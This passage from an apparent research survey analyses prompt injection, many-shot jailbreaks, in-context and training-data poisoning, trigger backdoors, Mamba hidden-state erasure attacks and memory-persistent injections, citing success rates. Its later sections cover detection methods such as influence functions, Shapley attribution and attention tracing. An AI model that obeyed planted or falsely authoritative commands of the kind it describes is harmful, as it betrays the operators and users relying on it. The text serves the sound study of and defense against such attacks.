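where N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b the number of harmless ones. A β₂ of zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a negative value means dilution and a positive value means amplification. In the table, the last column converts β₂ into the effect of adding 31 harmless demonstrations, which multiplies the odds of compliance by 32^β₂ if the logarithms are natural.

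| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Change in odds from 31 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | −46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | −50% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | +12% |

For Llama and Gemma, the number of harmful demonstrations matters, and so does their fraction of the total. If harmful demonstrations alone had brought Gemma to 50% compliance, adding 31 harmless ones would reduce it to about 33%. For OLMo, only the number of harmful demonstrations had a detectable effect. The amplification in GPT-OSS is small. It would raise a compliance rate of 10% to about 11%, and with about 42,000 responses in the analysis, even a slight effect can be statistically significant.

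Dilution can occur even if compliance depends on more than the fraction of harmful demonstrations. If only the fraction mattered, doubling the numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations would leave compliance unchanged, and β₁ and β₂ would roughly cancel. Dai and Patel report β₂ but not β₁, so their regression doesn't show how many harmless demonstrations would offset a harmful one.

The plain Bayesian sum predicts the result for OLMo. A model that answers everything and a model that refuses only harmful requests would both answer an ordinary question, so a harmless demonstration doesn't favor either one. The sum doesn't explain the dilution in Llama and Gemma. Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B discounts evidence as the context gets longer, and harmless demonstrations lengthen the context. But a discount can only shrink the effect of the harmful demonstrations toward zero,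 so it can't make the model safer than it was without them.

With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations at all, so the harmless examples must have counted against the attacker's task. Dai and Patel suggest that these examples, though unrelated to safety, reinforce the model's persona as a helpful and harmless assistant. They leave open whether an operator could use this as a defense, and they did not include demonstrations of an assistant refusing harmful requests, which would contradict the attacker directly and might weaken the attack more.

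### Order and training

Two contexts with the same k and ε can have very different effects if their demonstrations are in a different order. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five ways. Except in GPT-OSS, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, just before the question. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Placing the harmful ones last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo.

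Putting the harmful demonstrations first or in the middle gave nearly the same result, although the middle is closer to the question. Compliance seems to depend on whether any appear near the end. With 16 harmful demonstrations among 64, Gemma complied with 51% of requests when they came last and 22–32% in the other arrangements. With 48 among 64, alternating them with the others worked slightly better than putting them last, probably because many were still near the end.

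This recency effect does not explain the dilution, because the harmless demonstrations came first in that experiment and adding more never moved the harmful ones away from the question. But recency does limit what an operator can infer from the number of planted demonstrations, since a few at the end of a context may have more effect than a larger number near the beginning.

A model's training also changes the effect of harmless examples. Dai and Patel repeated the experiment on published versions of OLMo from three stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, β₂ was +0.092, so 31 harmless demonstrations would raise the odds of compliance by about 38%. After DPO, which trains the model on preferences, β₂ was −0.011 and no longer significant, and it barely changed after a last stage of reinforcement learning. The early version apparently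 generalized from cooperation in general to cooperation with harmful requests, and DPO removed that link. The comparison covers only one family of models, so the same training might affect others differently.

A model can also learn several things from one set of demonstrations at different rates. In another experiment, every sample answer began with the same neutral opening. Llama copied the opening in 87% of its refusals, so it had learned the format without learning to comply. Gemma almost never copied a demonstrated opening when it refused. In Bayesian terms, Llama had a strong prior against complying but almost none against a new format. An attack success rate therefore measures resistance to only one behavior, and a model with a low rate may still be learning other things from the attacker's examples.

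### When nothing in the weights resists

Jailbreaks have to overcome safety training. Far fewer corrupted examples do harm when the task is new to the model. Jiao and colleagues deliberately chose tasks of this kind and found that one corrupted demonstration cut accuracy by 16 points on average. In one task, models learned invented words for colors and objects. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 3% of these questions right without demonstrations and 99% with four correct ones.

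The researchers also found the conflict inside the models. With four correct demonstrations of an arithmetic operation, one model's last layer gave the correct operation a probability of 53% and the false one none. When one of the four demonstrations was false, those figures changed to 39% and 22%. The correct operation was then less than twice as probable as the false one, although three times as many demonstrations supported it. Writing out their reasoning before giving their final answers did not protect the models from the false example.

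ICLPoison, an attack by He et al., corrupts every demonstration but limits the changes to each one. It leaves the labels correct and makes up to five small changes to each demonstration's text, chosen to disturb the model's internal state as much as possible. When the changes replaced words with synonyms, Llama 2's accuracy on film reviews fell from 88.6% to 18.5%. Random labels reduced it only to 82.1%. Guessing would give 50%, well above 18.5%, so the altered text did more than deprive the model of useful examples.

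They then altered only part of the pool that supplied the five demonstrations. Altering 10% of the pool lowered accuracy by a little over 7 points, and altering 20% lowered it by about 15. These losses are close to a tenth and a fifth of the 70 points lost when every demonstration was altered, so on average the damage grew in proportion to ε.

That average includes many contexts with no altered demonstration, because 59% of random draws of five contain none when 10% of the pool is altered. In the contexts with at least one, accuracy must therefore have fallen by about 17 points on average, close to the loss that Jiao and colleagues found from a single corrupted rule. The number of demonstrations stayed at five, so k and ε rose together and the experiment can't show which of them matters. GPT-4 lost less accuracy, falling from 95.1% to 81.5% on film reviews when every demonstration contained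 synonyms that He and colleagues had chosen using Llama 2.

### From the context to training

Poisoned examples on one topic can also affect a model's behavior on others. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) found that narrow examples in the context can do the same. This fits the Bayesian account if the examples are evidence of a general trait, such as carelessness about harm, and not just of a rule for one topic. It also means that the number of poisoned examples on one topic may understate the risk on other topics.

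Poisoning in training and in context can also be compared by the number of corrupted examples an attack needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase without changing its other behavior.

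The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training text, therefore predicted success.

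Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German, which took 50 to 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes they tried. According to formulas they fitted to the results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as log log n, where n is the dataset size. A hundredfold increase in n would then require only about three more for Llama and five more for GPT-3.5-turbo. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit equally well.

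This resembles OLMo's behavior in context, where only the number of harmful demonstrations mattered, but differs from Llama's. Additional clean data in fine-tuning had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the same model complied less often when Dai and Patel added harmless demonstrations to its context.

The trigger probably accounts for much of the difference. Clean training examples don't contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence about what the model should do when it appears. Every example that does contain it is contaminated, however much other text the model reads. Targeted poisoning of rare topics is similar, because safety there depends on the number of honest items about the same question. The many-shot attacks have no trigger, so harmless demonstrations and the attacker's final request look like parts of the same conversation. A closer comparison would put a trigger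 in the harmful demonstrations and then add harmless ones without it.

Clean data that contradicts the attack does weaken it in training. Souly and colleagues further fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo models that had the German backdoor, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%. The order of examples also mattered, as it does in a context. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. Poisoned examples at the end worked if there were enough of them, and spreading them throughout worked best.

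The absolute numbers are not comparable. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), while in the demonstration experiments a few dozen short exchanges, and sometimes a single one, were enough to change a model's answers. Training also compresses a huge amount of text into lasting weights, whereas text in a context only has to influence the next answer. An attacker who can write into a context therefore needs far less text than one who can only write into the training data, but has to insert it again for each new conversation.

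## Why one injected instruction can outweigh a long context

Most real prompt injections contain no demonstrations. The attacker hides a sentence or short paragraph that tells the model what to do, and the surrounding text neither supports nor contradicts the command. Tests on long documents show that a planted command does not lose influence as the legitimate text around it grows, as it would if it worked like one more training example.

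### One instruction in a long document

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests prompt injection on four tasks: reviewing a research paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change, and summarizing an email thread. Its documents run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, while most earlier tests used tens to a few hundred. Each task includes 100 documents generated with GPT-5, as well as real ones.

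Each attack plants one passage with a goal that suits the task: a score of 8 or 9 out of 9 for a paper, a verdict of "qualified" for an applicant, approval for a code change, or a certain link in the summary of an email thread. The simplest attack states the goal as a plain command, which takes 11 words in the paper review. A longer version, authority spoofing, gives the command in the name of someone senior, such as the conference chair, and may add false claims, for instance that the paper has won awards. The table shows how often two of the models did what the attacker wanted.

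| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no attack | Llama, plain command | Llama, false authority | GPT-4.1, no attack | GPT-4.1, plain command | GPT-4.1, false authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 3% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 59% | 79% |
| Résumé screening | 7% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 18% | 98% |
| Email summary | 0% | 21% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Code review | 13% | 34% | 87% | 27% | 30% | 86% |

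In a paper of 10,000 tokens, the plain command makes up just over 0.1% of the text, yet Llama gave all 100 papers the score the command specified. Plain commands were less reliable elsewhere. GPT-4o approved 27% of code changes both with and without the command. Injections that claimed false authority succeeded at least 68% of the time for every model and task in the main test.

Six of the eight models in that test are open models with three to eight billion parameters, so the highest rates mostly describe small models. Larger and newer models are still vulnerable. False authority succeeded against GPT-5.6 61% of the time on average across the four tasks, compared with 8% without an attack. Results on real documents were broadly similar. The plain command worked on 85% of papers that a conference had rejected, although false authority worked on only 42% of résumés.

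The contamination fraction ε doesn't help explain these rates because its value depends on the unit. The plain command is about 0.1% of the words in a long paper, but ε is 1 if the unit is the document, since the applicant wrote the whole résumé and the author wrote the whole paper. An attacker can also pursue several goals with one planted passage. When Liu and colleagues asked at once for a high score, only minor criticisms and an empty list of weaknesses, the attack achieved all three in 90% of paper reviews.

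### Adding honest text

In another test, the researchers kept the paper and the attack fixed and varied how much of the paper the model saw. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 92% of the time when the model saw only the abstract and 93% when it also saw two sections. The added text reduced the attacker's share of the context without weakening the attack.

For a defended model, more honest text made things worse. Meta SecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers fine-tuned to ignore instructions in untrusted text. On three earlier benchmarks with short contexts, attacks on it succeeded at most 1% of the time. In the long documents, they succeeded on 100% of papers and résumés, 71% of code changes and 40% of email threads. With the abstract alone, the rate was 0%, and with two more sections it was 2%. (For the full paper, this comparison lists 78%, which equals the model's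 average over all four tasks. The main results give 100% for paper review.)

This is the opposite of what happens when clean data dilutes poison. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may dilute the signal the defense relies on or change the relative positions of the trusted and planted instructions, but they tested neither explanation. They also caution that the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign may do better. How much the defense helps on email and code is uncertain, because the rates without it in that comparison, 97% and 94%, differ from the 70% and 87% reported elsewhere for the same model and attack.

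### A command as strong evidence

The Bayesian account can explain these results if a single command carries enormous weight, like the instruction worth +12 in the earlier example. Instruction tuning may give it that weight, because it trains models on many examples in which a request is followed by an answer that fulfills it. A sentence demanding a score of 8 or 9 is then far more probable if the task is to give that score than if it is to write an honest review. The rest of the paper, like the honest museum pages, doesn't count against the command, so its length makes little difference.

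The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest a minimum for that weight. The command raised success from 3 papers in 100 to all 100. Since 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 96%, the log-odds rose from −3.5 to at least +3.3. The command therefore added at least 6.7 to the log-odds, as much as about 13 demonstrations in the earlier worked example, where each added 0.5. For GPT-4o on résumés, the plain command raised success from 5% to 12%, adding about 1, while false authority raised it to 76%, adding about 4. These conversions are rough because they treat a success rate across many documents as the model's probability for a single one.

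This explanation keeps Bayes' rule but makes ε almost useless. The earlier limit on an attacker's influence, 2Bε, holds only if no single item can contribute more than B. A text context has no such cap, and an attacker can give a command more weight by wording it more persuasively.

The weight a model gives a command may depend on who seems to have written it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models judge the source of a text by how it sounds, even when a label gives the true source. Using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, they found that models represent injected text much like text from the role it imitates. In one attack, they inserted fake reasoning in the model's own style. It succeeded 60% of the time against leading models that almost never complied otherwise, and the degree of confusion predicted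 success before the model began its response. In Bayesian terms, style is evidence about the author, and a command from a user counts for more than one from a stranger. That would help explain why commands with false authority work better than plain ones.

### A command that selects a skill

Alternatively, a command may only select a skill that the model already has, such as writing a favorable review, and the model then applies that skill to the document. In that case, the model would not be estimating anything from the items in its context, so breakdown points and poison counts would not apply.

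*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* offers some support for this view. In it, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) studied function vectors, which are patterns of internal values that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. They averaged each attention head's output over prompts that contained correct examples of the task, then inserted each average into runs with shuffled labels to see which heads restored the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the 20 heads that did this best.

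They repeated the procedure with written instructions in place of examples. Adding the resulting vector to a model that saw only a bare question raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best cases. But examples and instructions relied on mostly different attention heads, sharing 7 of 20 in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 of 20 in the Llama-3.1-8B ones. The instruction vectors also worked better in instruction-tuned models, and vectors from those models could steer the untuned versions. Apparently the untuned model already had the skill, and tuning made it possible for an instruction to trigger it.

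This evidence does not settle the question. Vectors from demonstrations also trigger whole tasks, so demonstrations may select existing skills too, as Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account proposes. The overlap between the sets of heads is small but well above chance. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes small models that keep giving the standard answer to a familiar task when instructed to do something else. These models may have had no matching skill to select, or they may have had a strong prior for the familiar task.

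### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions when other material contradicts the command. An experimenter could plant one command and add demonstrations in which an assistant does the operator's task despite a similar command. If a command is evidence, each demonstration should weigh against it, and the command's success rate should fall along a smooth curve as demonstrations are added. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering a model's activations shifts such a curve sideways, so that the model needs fewer or more examples to reach the same behavior. A command should also shift the curve, and a more persuasive command should shift it further.

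*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives a formula for the tipping point, the number of examples at which a model becomes more likely than not to favor a task:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

Here b is the honest task's log-odds before any demonstrations, γ is the strength of the evidence from demonstrations, and α is the discount for longer contexts. Suppose γ is 0.5, and b is −6 after a plain command and −12 after a more persuasive one. With no discount, it takes 12 demonstrations to offset the plain command and 24 to offset the persuasive one. With α = 0.5, it takes 144 and 576.

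The experimenter can estimate b from the success rate without demonstrations, then check whether the formula predicts how many demonstrations it takes to offset each command. If a command only selects a skill, there is no reason to expect the formula to relate that success rate to the number of demonstrations needed.

The test needs a control, because adding demonstrations also makes the context longer. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) shows how to build one. In its experiments, only some of the demonstrations distinguish the correct task from its rivals. When none do, the total evidence stays at zero no matter how many demonstrations there are. Otherwise, it grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. So if commands are evidence, adding demonstrations that fit both the command and the honest task should not affect success.

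*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) found that models can stop following an instruction after repeated demonstrations contradict it, and follow the demonstrated pattern instead. A command's success also varies with its wording. It therefore seems more likely that models weigh a command as evidence alongside the demonstrations than that the command acts as a switch demonstrations can't reverse. Commands may still add to the total evidence through different parts of the network than demonstrations do.

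### Where the instruction appears

Most poisoning theory treats a dataset as unordered, but an instruction's position in a context can affect whether it succeeds. In code review, the planted instruction succeeded 53% of the time on the first line, 85% in the middle and 87% on the last line. The effect was smaller in email summaries, where success rose from 62% at the front to 70% at the end. Résumé screening showed no effect because the success rate was 100% at every position. Dai and Patel found a similar advantage for harmful demonstrations placed last.

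However, models sometimes follow an earlier instruction over a later one. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as different ways of capitalizing the same field names. When two of these instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, the range was 23% to 63%. A command pasted into the user's own message may therefore be weaker than the same command in a later message.

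This seems to conflict with the code-review result, where injections worked better when placed later in a single document. But the code-review attack did not contradict an equally specific instruction, because the operator had asked for a decision and the attacker specified which one.

Laddha and colleagues also searched the replies for wording that pointed out a conflict or hedged about it. They found it in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions. In poisoning theory, a learner can sometimes tolerate more corruption by treating contradictions as signs of tampering, but these models seldom indicated that they had noticed one.

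For an agent, the position of the planted text also determines whether the model reads it at all. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested agents that alternate between reasoning and calling tools. Each of the 20 tasks normally took three tool calls, and Rashidi planted a command in the result of one call. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate fell from 60% at the first call to 0% at the fourth and fifth.

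| Call with the planted text | Never reached | Reached but not followed | Followed | Success among trials that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 3 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the decline happened because agents finished before they reached the planted text. Only seven trials reached it at each of the second and third calls, so the lower rates there could be due to chance. No task's normal sequence included a fourth or fifth call. The decline is therefore not good evidence that agents grow more resistant as they work.

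Rashidi calculates that cleaning only the first tool's result would have covered 67% of the successful attacks. That figure depends on the tasks being short and on attackers not moving their text elsewhere. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed a planted command. But it called no tools in 9 of the 20 trials with planted text in the first result, so only the other 11 tested its resistance.

### Text that erases earlier text

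A transformer can attend to any earlier token in its context. A recurrent model reads the text once and keeps a running summary of it, called the hidden state. Mamba, a model of this kind, updates its state at each token by the rule

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

where xₜ represents the current token, Aₜ sets how much of the old state remains, and Bₜ sets how much of the new token enters. Both depend on the token itself, so whoever chooses the tokens also influences what the model forgets. If each token in a planted string shrinks the old state to at most a fraction ρ of its size, then L tokens leave at most ρᴸ of it. With ρ = 0.3, six tokens leave less than 0.1%.

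*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested short strings for their effect on a model's state. After the best six-token string, the state in the model's first block was almost the same whether or not other text had come before the string. The paper then tested recall by giving models a research abstract, a planted string, six more abstracts, and true-or-false questions about the first abstract.

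Mamba-2.8b answered 61.5% of the questions correctly without a planted string. Five of seven strings lowered its accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, much of its 11.5-point lead over guessing. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, stayed nearly perfect. Mamba's accuracy could fall even when the string didn't mention forgetting. It dropped 5.4 points with a string that imitated a finished task and described the content as safely kept, and 7.5 points with a matching string that described it as deleted.

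Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba layers with attention, kept its recall under the same seven strings. But when the researchers put similar text before an injected command, the injection success rate rose from 49% to 74%. The rate rose from 40% to 51% for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 27% to 17% for Llama-3.3-70B. The added text included standard persuasive tricks, such as telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, so erasure may account for only part of Jamba's increase.

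In poisoning terms, this attacker both removes honest items and adds corrupted ones, as in nasty noise. The planted strings that cause the erasure also produce unusual internal values in Mamba, which *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) used to detect them in résumés.

### Who supplied the text

An operator's software assembles the context, so it has a record of which text came from the operator, the user, a tool or a stranger. It usually passes this information to the model by placing each text in a message with a labeled role. Most defenders against data poisoning lack this advantage. People who train models on web pages, for example, often can't tell who wrote a given item.

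Models use these labels poorly. In both Qwen families that Laddha and colleagues tested, the models usually followed later lines over a conflicting operator instruction at the start, even though that instruction was in the system message, which is supposed to have the highest authority. On tasks that involved choosing a tool or a file location, they followed the instruction 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it was in the system message than when it was labeled text in a user message. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained to rank message roles, did better and mostly followed the operator when they acted. Even when a prompt stated which of two sources had priority, no model reliably obeyed the ranking in 95% of replies.

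The failure does not seem to come from a lack of information inside the model. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models the same command either as a request to carry out or as text to summarize, with and without quotation marks. In both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a probe given one random example of each role could tell which was which about 92% of the time, even when the link between quotation marks and role was the reverse of what it had seen in training.

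They then tested at which layers this information could change behavior. They paired a weather request with a calculation request, then copied into one run only the part of the other run's internal state that lies along the direction separating instructions from data. This never changed which tool Qwen chose at the layers they tested up to layer 16. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of pairs, while copying everything except that part changed it in 4% to 7%. The role can therefore be read at earlier layers than those where editing it affects the model's action.

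Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, however, so the test doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to determine whether to follow an instruction. In simulated attacks on an agent using the messaging service Slack, edits along the same direction left the attack success rate near its original 34.6%. Edits along a direction computed from earlier successful and failed attacks lowered it to 21.2%. These results are compatible with role confusion, because in the probe experiment the user's wording made the role clear and no attacker was imitating a user.

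### Can a model separate instructions from data?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can make an ordinary transformer separate instructions from data perfectly. Their theorem assumes that trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers, with no tamper-proof mechanism in the architecture to keep them apart. It also assumes that those layers determine security-relevant behavior, such as whether the model refuses a request, calls a tool or writes to memory, and that the internal representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap at least slightly.

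Under these assumptions, they prove that training cannot guarantee a property they call semantic-faithful control. A model with this property may base its decisions on what an untrusted text means, but not on how the text is encoded. Rewriting a request in a different alphabet or adding a meaningless string to it should therefore not change the model's decision.

The proof begins with the overlap. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error in telling them apart is

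½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. At TV = 0.9, even the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time. The next step is that attention mixes values from untrusted tokens into the calculation behind each decision. A defense inside the model must therefore rely on what the model learned in training. But training covers a finite number of encodings and an attacker can always invent another, so good behavior on the training examples guarantees nothing about the rest.

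The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't give a rate at which attacks must succeed, whereas Kearns and Li's bound on poisoning gives a number. The theorem's last step applies to almost any learned classifier. The property it concerns also differs from resistance to prompt injection, since a model that obeyed every planted command in every encoding would satisfy it. In a small test, Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models refused every time, although the attacks changed the length and wording of some replies.

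The theorem's assumptions show what a designer could change. The theorem does not apply if the model processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, if the architecture blocks attention from untrusted text to the parts that make decisions, or if software outside the model decides which tools the model may use.

### How long the effect lasts

A planted instruction disappears when the context ends unless the agent saves it to memory. Many agents keep notes for later conversations, so an attacker needs to get an instruction saved only once. If an agent has a 1% chance of saving a planted instruction in each conversation, the chance that it has saved at least one after 100 conversations is 63%.

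Saving also changes the apparent source of the text. Text from a stranger's web page later appears to be the assistant's own note, and the advantage of knowing where it came from disappears unless the software records the source.

Yu and colleagues found that attacks through stored memory succeeded 62.4% of the time against Qwen-2.5-7B and 58.7% against Llama-3.1-8B. Edits to the models' internal values, based on the difference between trusted system text and untrusted retrieved memory, lowered these rates to 21.5% and 19.8%. Edits designed for memory attacks did little against attacks through tool results, and vice versa.

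## Finding the injected text

An operator who can find planted text can delete it from the context and from any memory where the assistant saved it. Researchers who study data poisoning search training sets mainly by measuring how much each item affects what the model learns or by looking for items that differ from the rest. Both methods have counterparts for contexts, but a context may hold only ten passages, far fewer than the thousands of items in a training set.

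### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's error on a test question would change if one training item counted slightly more, without retraining the model. Giving item zᵢ more weight moves the trained weights in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ), where ∇L(zᵢ) is the gradient of the item's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by the gradient at the test question gives the change in that question's loss. With the sign reversed, so that a positive number means a helpful item, the influence is

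I(zᵢ, z_test) = ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ).

Suppose a learner estimates a ticket price θ with the loss ½(θ − z)². Nine pages give 12 euros and the reseller's page gives 30, so the best estimate is the mean, 13.8. Here H = 1, and a page's influence is the estimate's error on the test answer times its error on that page. When the test answer is the true price of 12 euros, each correct page has an influence of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, and the reseller's page has an influence of 1.8 × (−16.2) ≈ −29.2, where the negative sign marks the page as harmful.

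Unlike this calculation, self-influence doesn't require the true price, because each item serves as its own test question. The reseller's page stands out with a self-influence of 262, compared with 3.24 for each honest page. But if five of the ten pages gave a price of 30 euros, the mean would be 21 and every page would have a self-influence of 81, so none would stand out.

In-context learning changes no weights, so there is nothing to differentiate directly. *DETAIL* (2024) gets around this by treating the transformer as an internal optimizer, as in von Oswald's construction. It takes the model's hidden state m(xᵢ) for each demonstration and finds weights β that predict the labels from these states, using the loss

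(m(xᵢ)β − yᵢ)² + λ‖β‖².

The second term keeps the weights small. The influence formula then applies to β, and one pass through the model gives the self-influence of every demonstration.

The experimenters built contexts of 20 demonstrations and flipped four labels in each. They replaced the labels with meaningless letters, so the models had to learn from the demonstrations. Checking demonstrations in order of self-influence uncovered the flipped labels much sooner than leave-one-out, which removes one demonstration at a time and did little better than chance. The self-influence method was also about ten times faster. Using Vicuna-7b's scores to remove ten of 20 demonstrations made GPT-3.5 on average 18 percentage points more accurate than removing ten at random.

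These results only weakly support the gradient-descent account. DETAIL fits its own regression to the hidden states, so it could find mislabeled items even if the model learned in some other way. The flipped labels were also random, and an attacker would choose them more carefully. A more basic limit for prompt injection is that a planted command has no label yᵢ to compare with a prediction.

### Removing passages and rerunning the model

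Removal tests work on any text and require no assumptions about how the model learns. Let v(R) be the probability that the model gives a particular answer when its context consists of the set of passages R. The leave-one-out score of a passage is v for the whole context minus v for the context without that passage.

The score fails when two passages have the same effect. Suppose a context holds a legitimate passage A and two planted passages, B and C, that each give the false price of 30 euros. Either planted passage is enough to make the model answer "30 euros", so v is 1 if B or C is present and 0 otherwise. Removing only one of them leaves v at 1, so B and C both score zero, the same as A.

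The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, solves this problem. A passage's Shapley value is the average amount it raises v when the passages are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. B comes before C in three of the six orders and raises v by 1 only in those, so its value is ½. C also gets ½, and A gets zero.

Testing the model on each passage alone takes less compute. This exposes B and C in this example, but it would not if each contained only part of the attack, as when a false answer is split among several documents.

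| Case | B and C: leave-one-out | B and C: each alone | B and C: Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both passages are needed | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for long contexts, because 200 passages have 2²⁰⁰ subsets. Researchers usually average over a few random orderings of the passages instead. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) narrow the search by dividing the context into groups of passages, scoring the groups, keeping the K highest-scoring ones, splitting those in half and repeating until each group is a single passage. They prove that, with Shapley scores, this method finds all the responsible passages in both cases in the table if K is at least the number of such passages.

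*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) uses the attention that each passage receives as the model produces its answer to find the injected text. Redundancy is a problem here too, because attention weights sum to one, so if m tokens have identical keys, each can get at most 1/m of the attention. AttnTrace measures attention in 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, so that copies appear together less often. Within each passage, it averages the attention on only the five tokens that receive the most.

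Both teams used Llama-3.1-8B in their main tests. In one test, the context was about 11,000 words, divided into 100-word passages, and the same command appeared at five random places. In the other, a search returned 50 passages from a collection that contained five false ones for each question. Each method had to flag five passages, and the table shows what share of them were planted.

| Method | Commands: correct suspects | Seconds | False passages: correct suspects | Seconds |
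|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 | 24% | 33 |
| Shapley, random orders | 68% | 456 | 82% | 152 |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 4 | 87% | 2 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 | 89% | 144 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 | 96% | 9 |

Leave-one-out did badly because the planted texts were redundant, as in the three-passage example. Testing each passage alone did well for the same reason, and took about a hundredth of TracLLM's time. But when an attack on GPT-4o-mini needed two planted passages together, testing each passage alone found only 14% of them, compared with 95% for TracLLM and 98% for AttnTrace.

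Finding the passages also lets a defender undo the attack. With three planted commands in the context, deleting the five passages TracLLM identified cut the attack success rate from 77% to 3%. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) searches at a finer scale. It masks stretches of characters and reruns the model to find the smallest span whose removal stops the bad answer.

Users of closed models can't see attention weights, but they can use an open model's weights instead. In one case, GPT-4o-mini strongly recommended accepting a real research paper that contained a hidden instruction to reviewers. AttnTrace, running on Llama-3.1-8B, took 36 seconds to search the 18,350-word paper and rank the 100-word segment containing the instruction first. Wang, Geng and colleagues also optimized planted text to attract little attention. AttnTrace found this text whenever it still changed the answer, but they tested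 this on only one dataset and one model.

### Outliers in a training set

Other methods look for poison without measuring its effect on an answer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start by training a network on the suspect data. For each label, they collect the network's internal representation of every image and subtract the average. They then find the direction v along which the representations vary most, and give image i the score

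τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²,

where R(xᵢ) is its representation and R̄ is the average. They delete the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the suspected number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

The method works because a network learns to represent a backdoor trigger strongly, which makes its representations of poisoned images differ from those of clean ones. On a dataset with 5,000 images per label, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor. Deleting the outliers reduced the rate of triggered errors to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Activation clustering, a related method, detects poisoned groups in the same kind of representations.

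Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance of each group in any direction. The means must be about 11σ apart at ε = 5% and about 35σ apart at ε = 0.5%, so rarer poison has to differ more from the clean data for the guarantee to apply.

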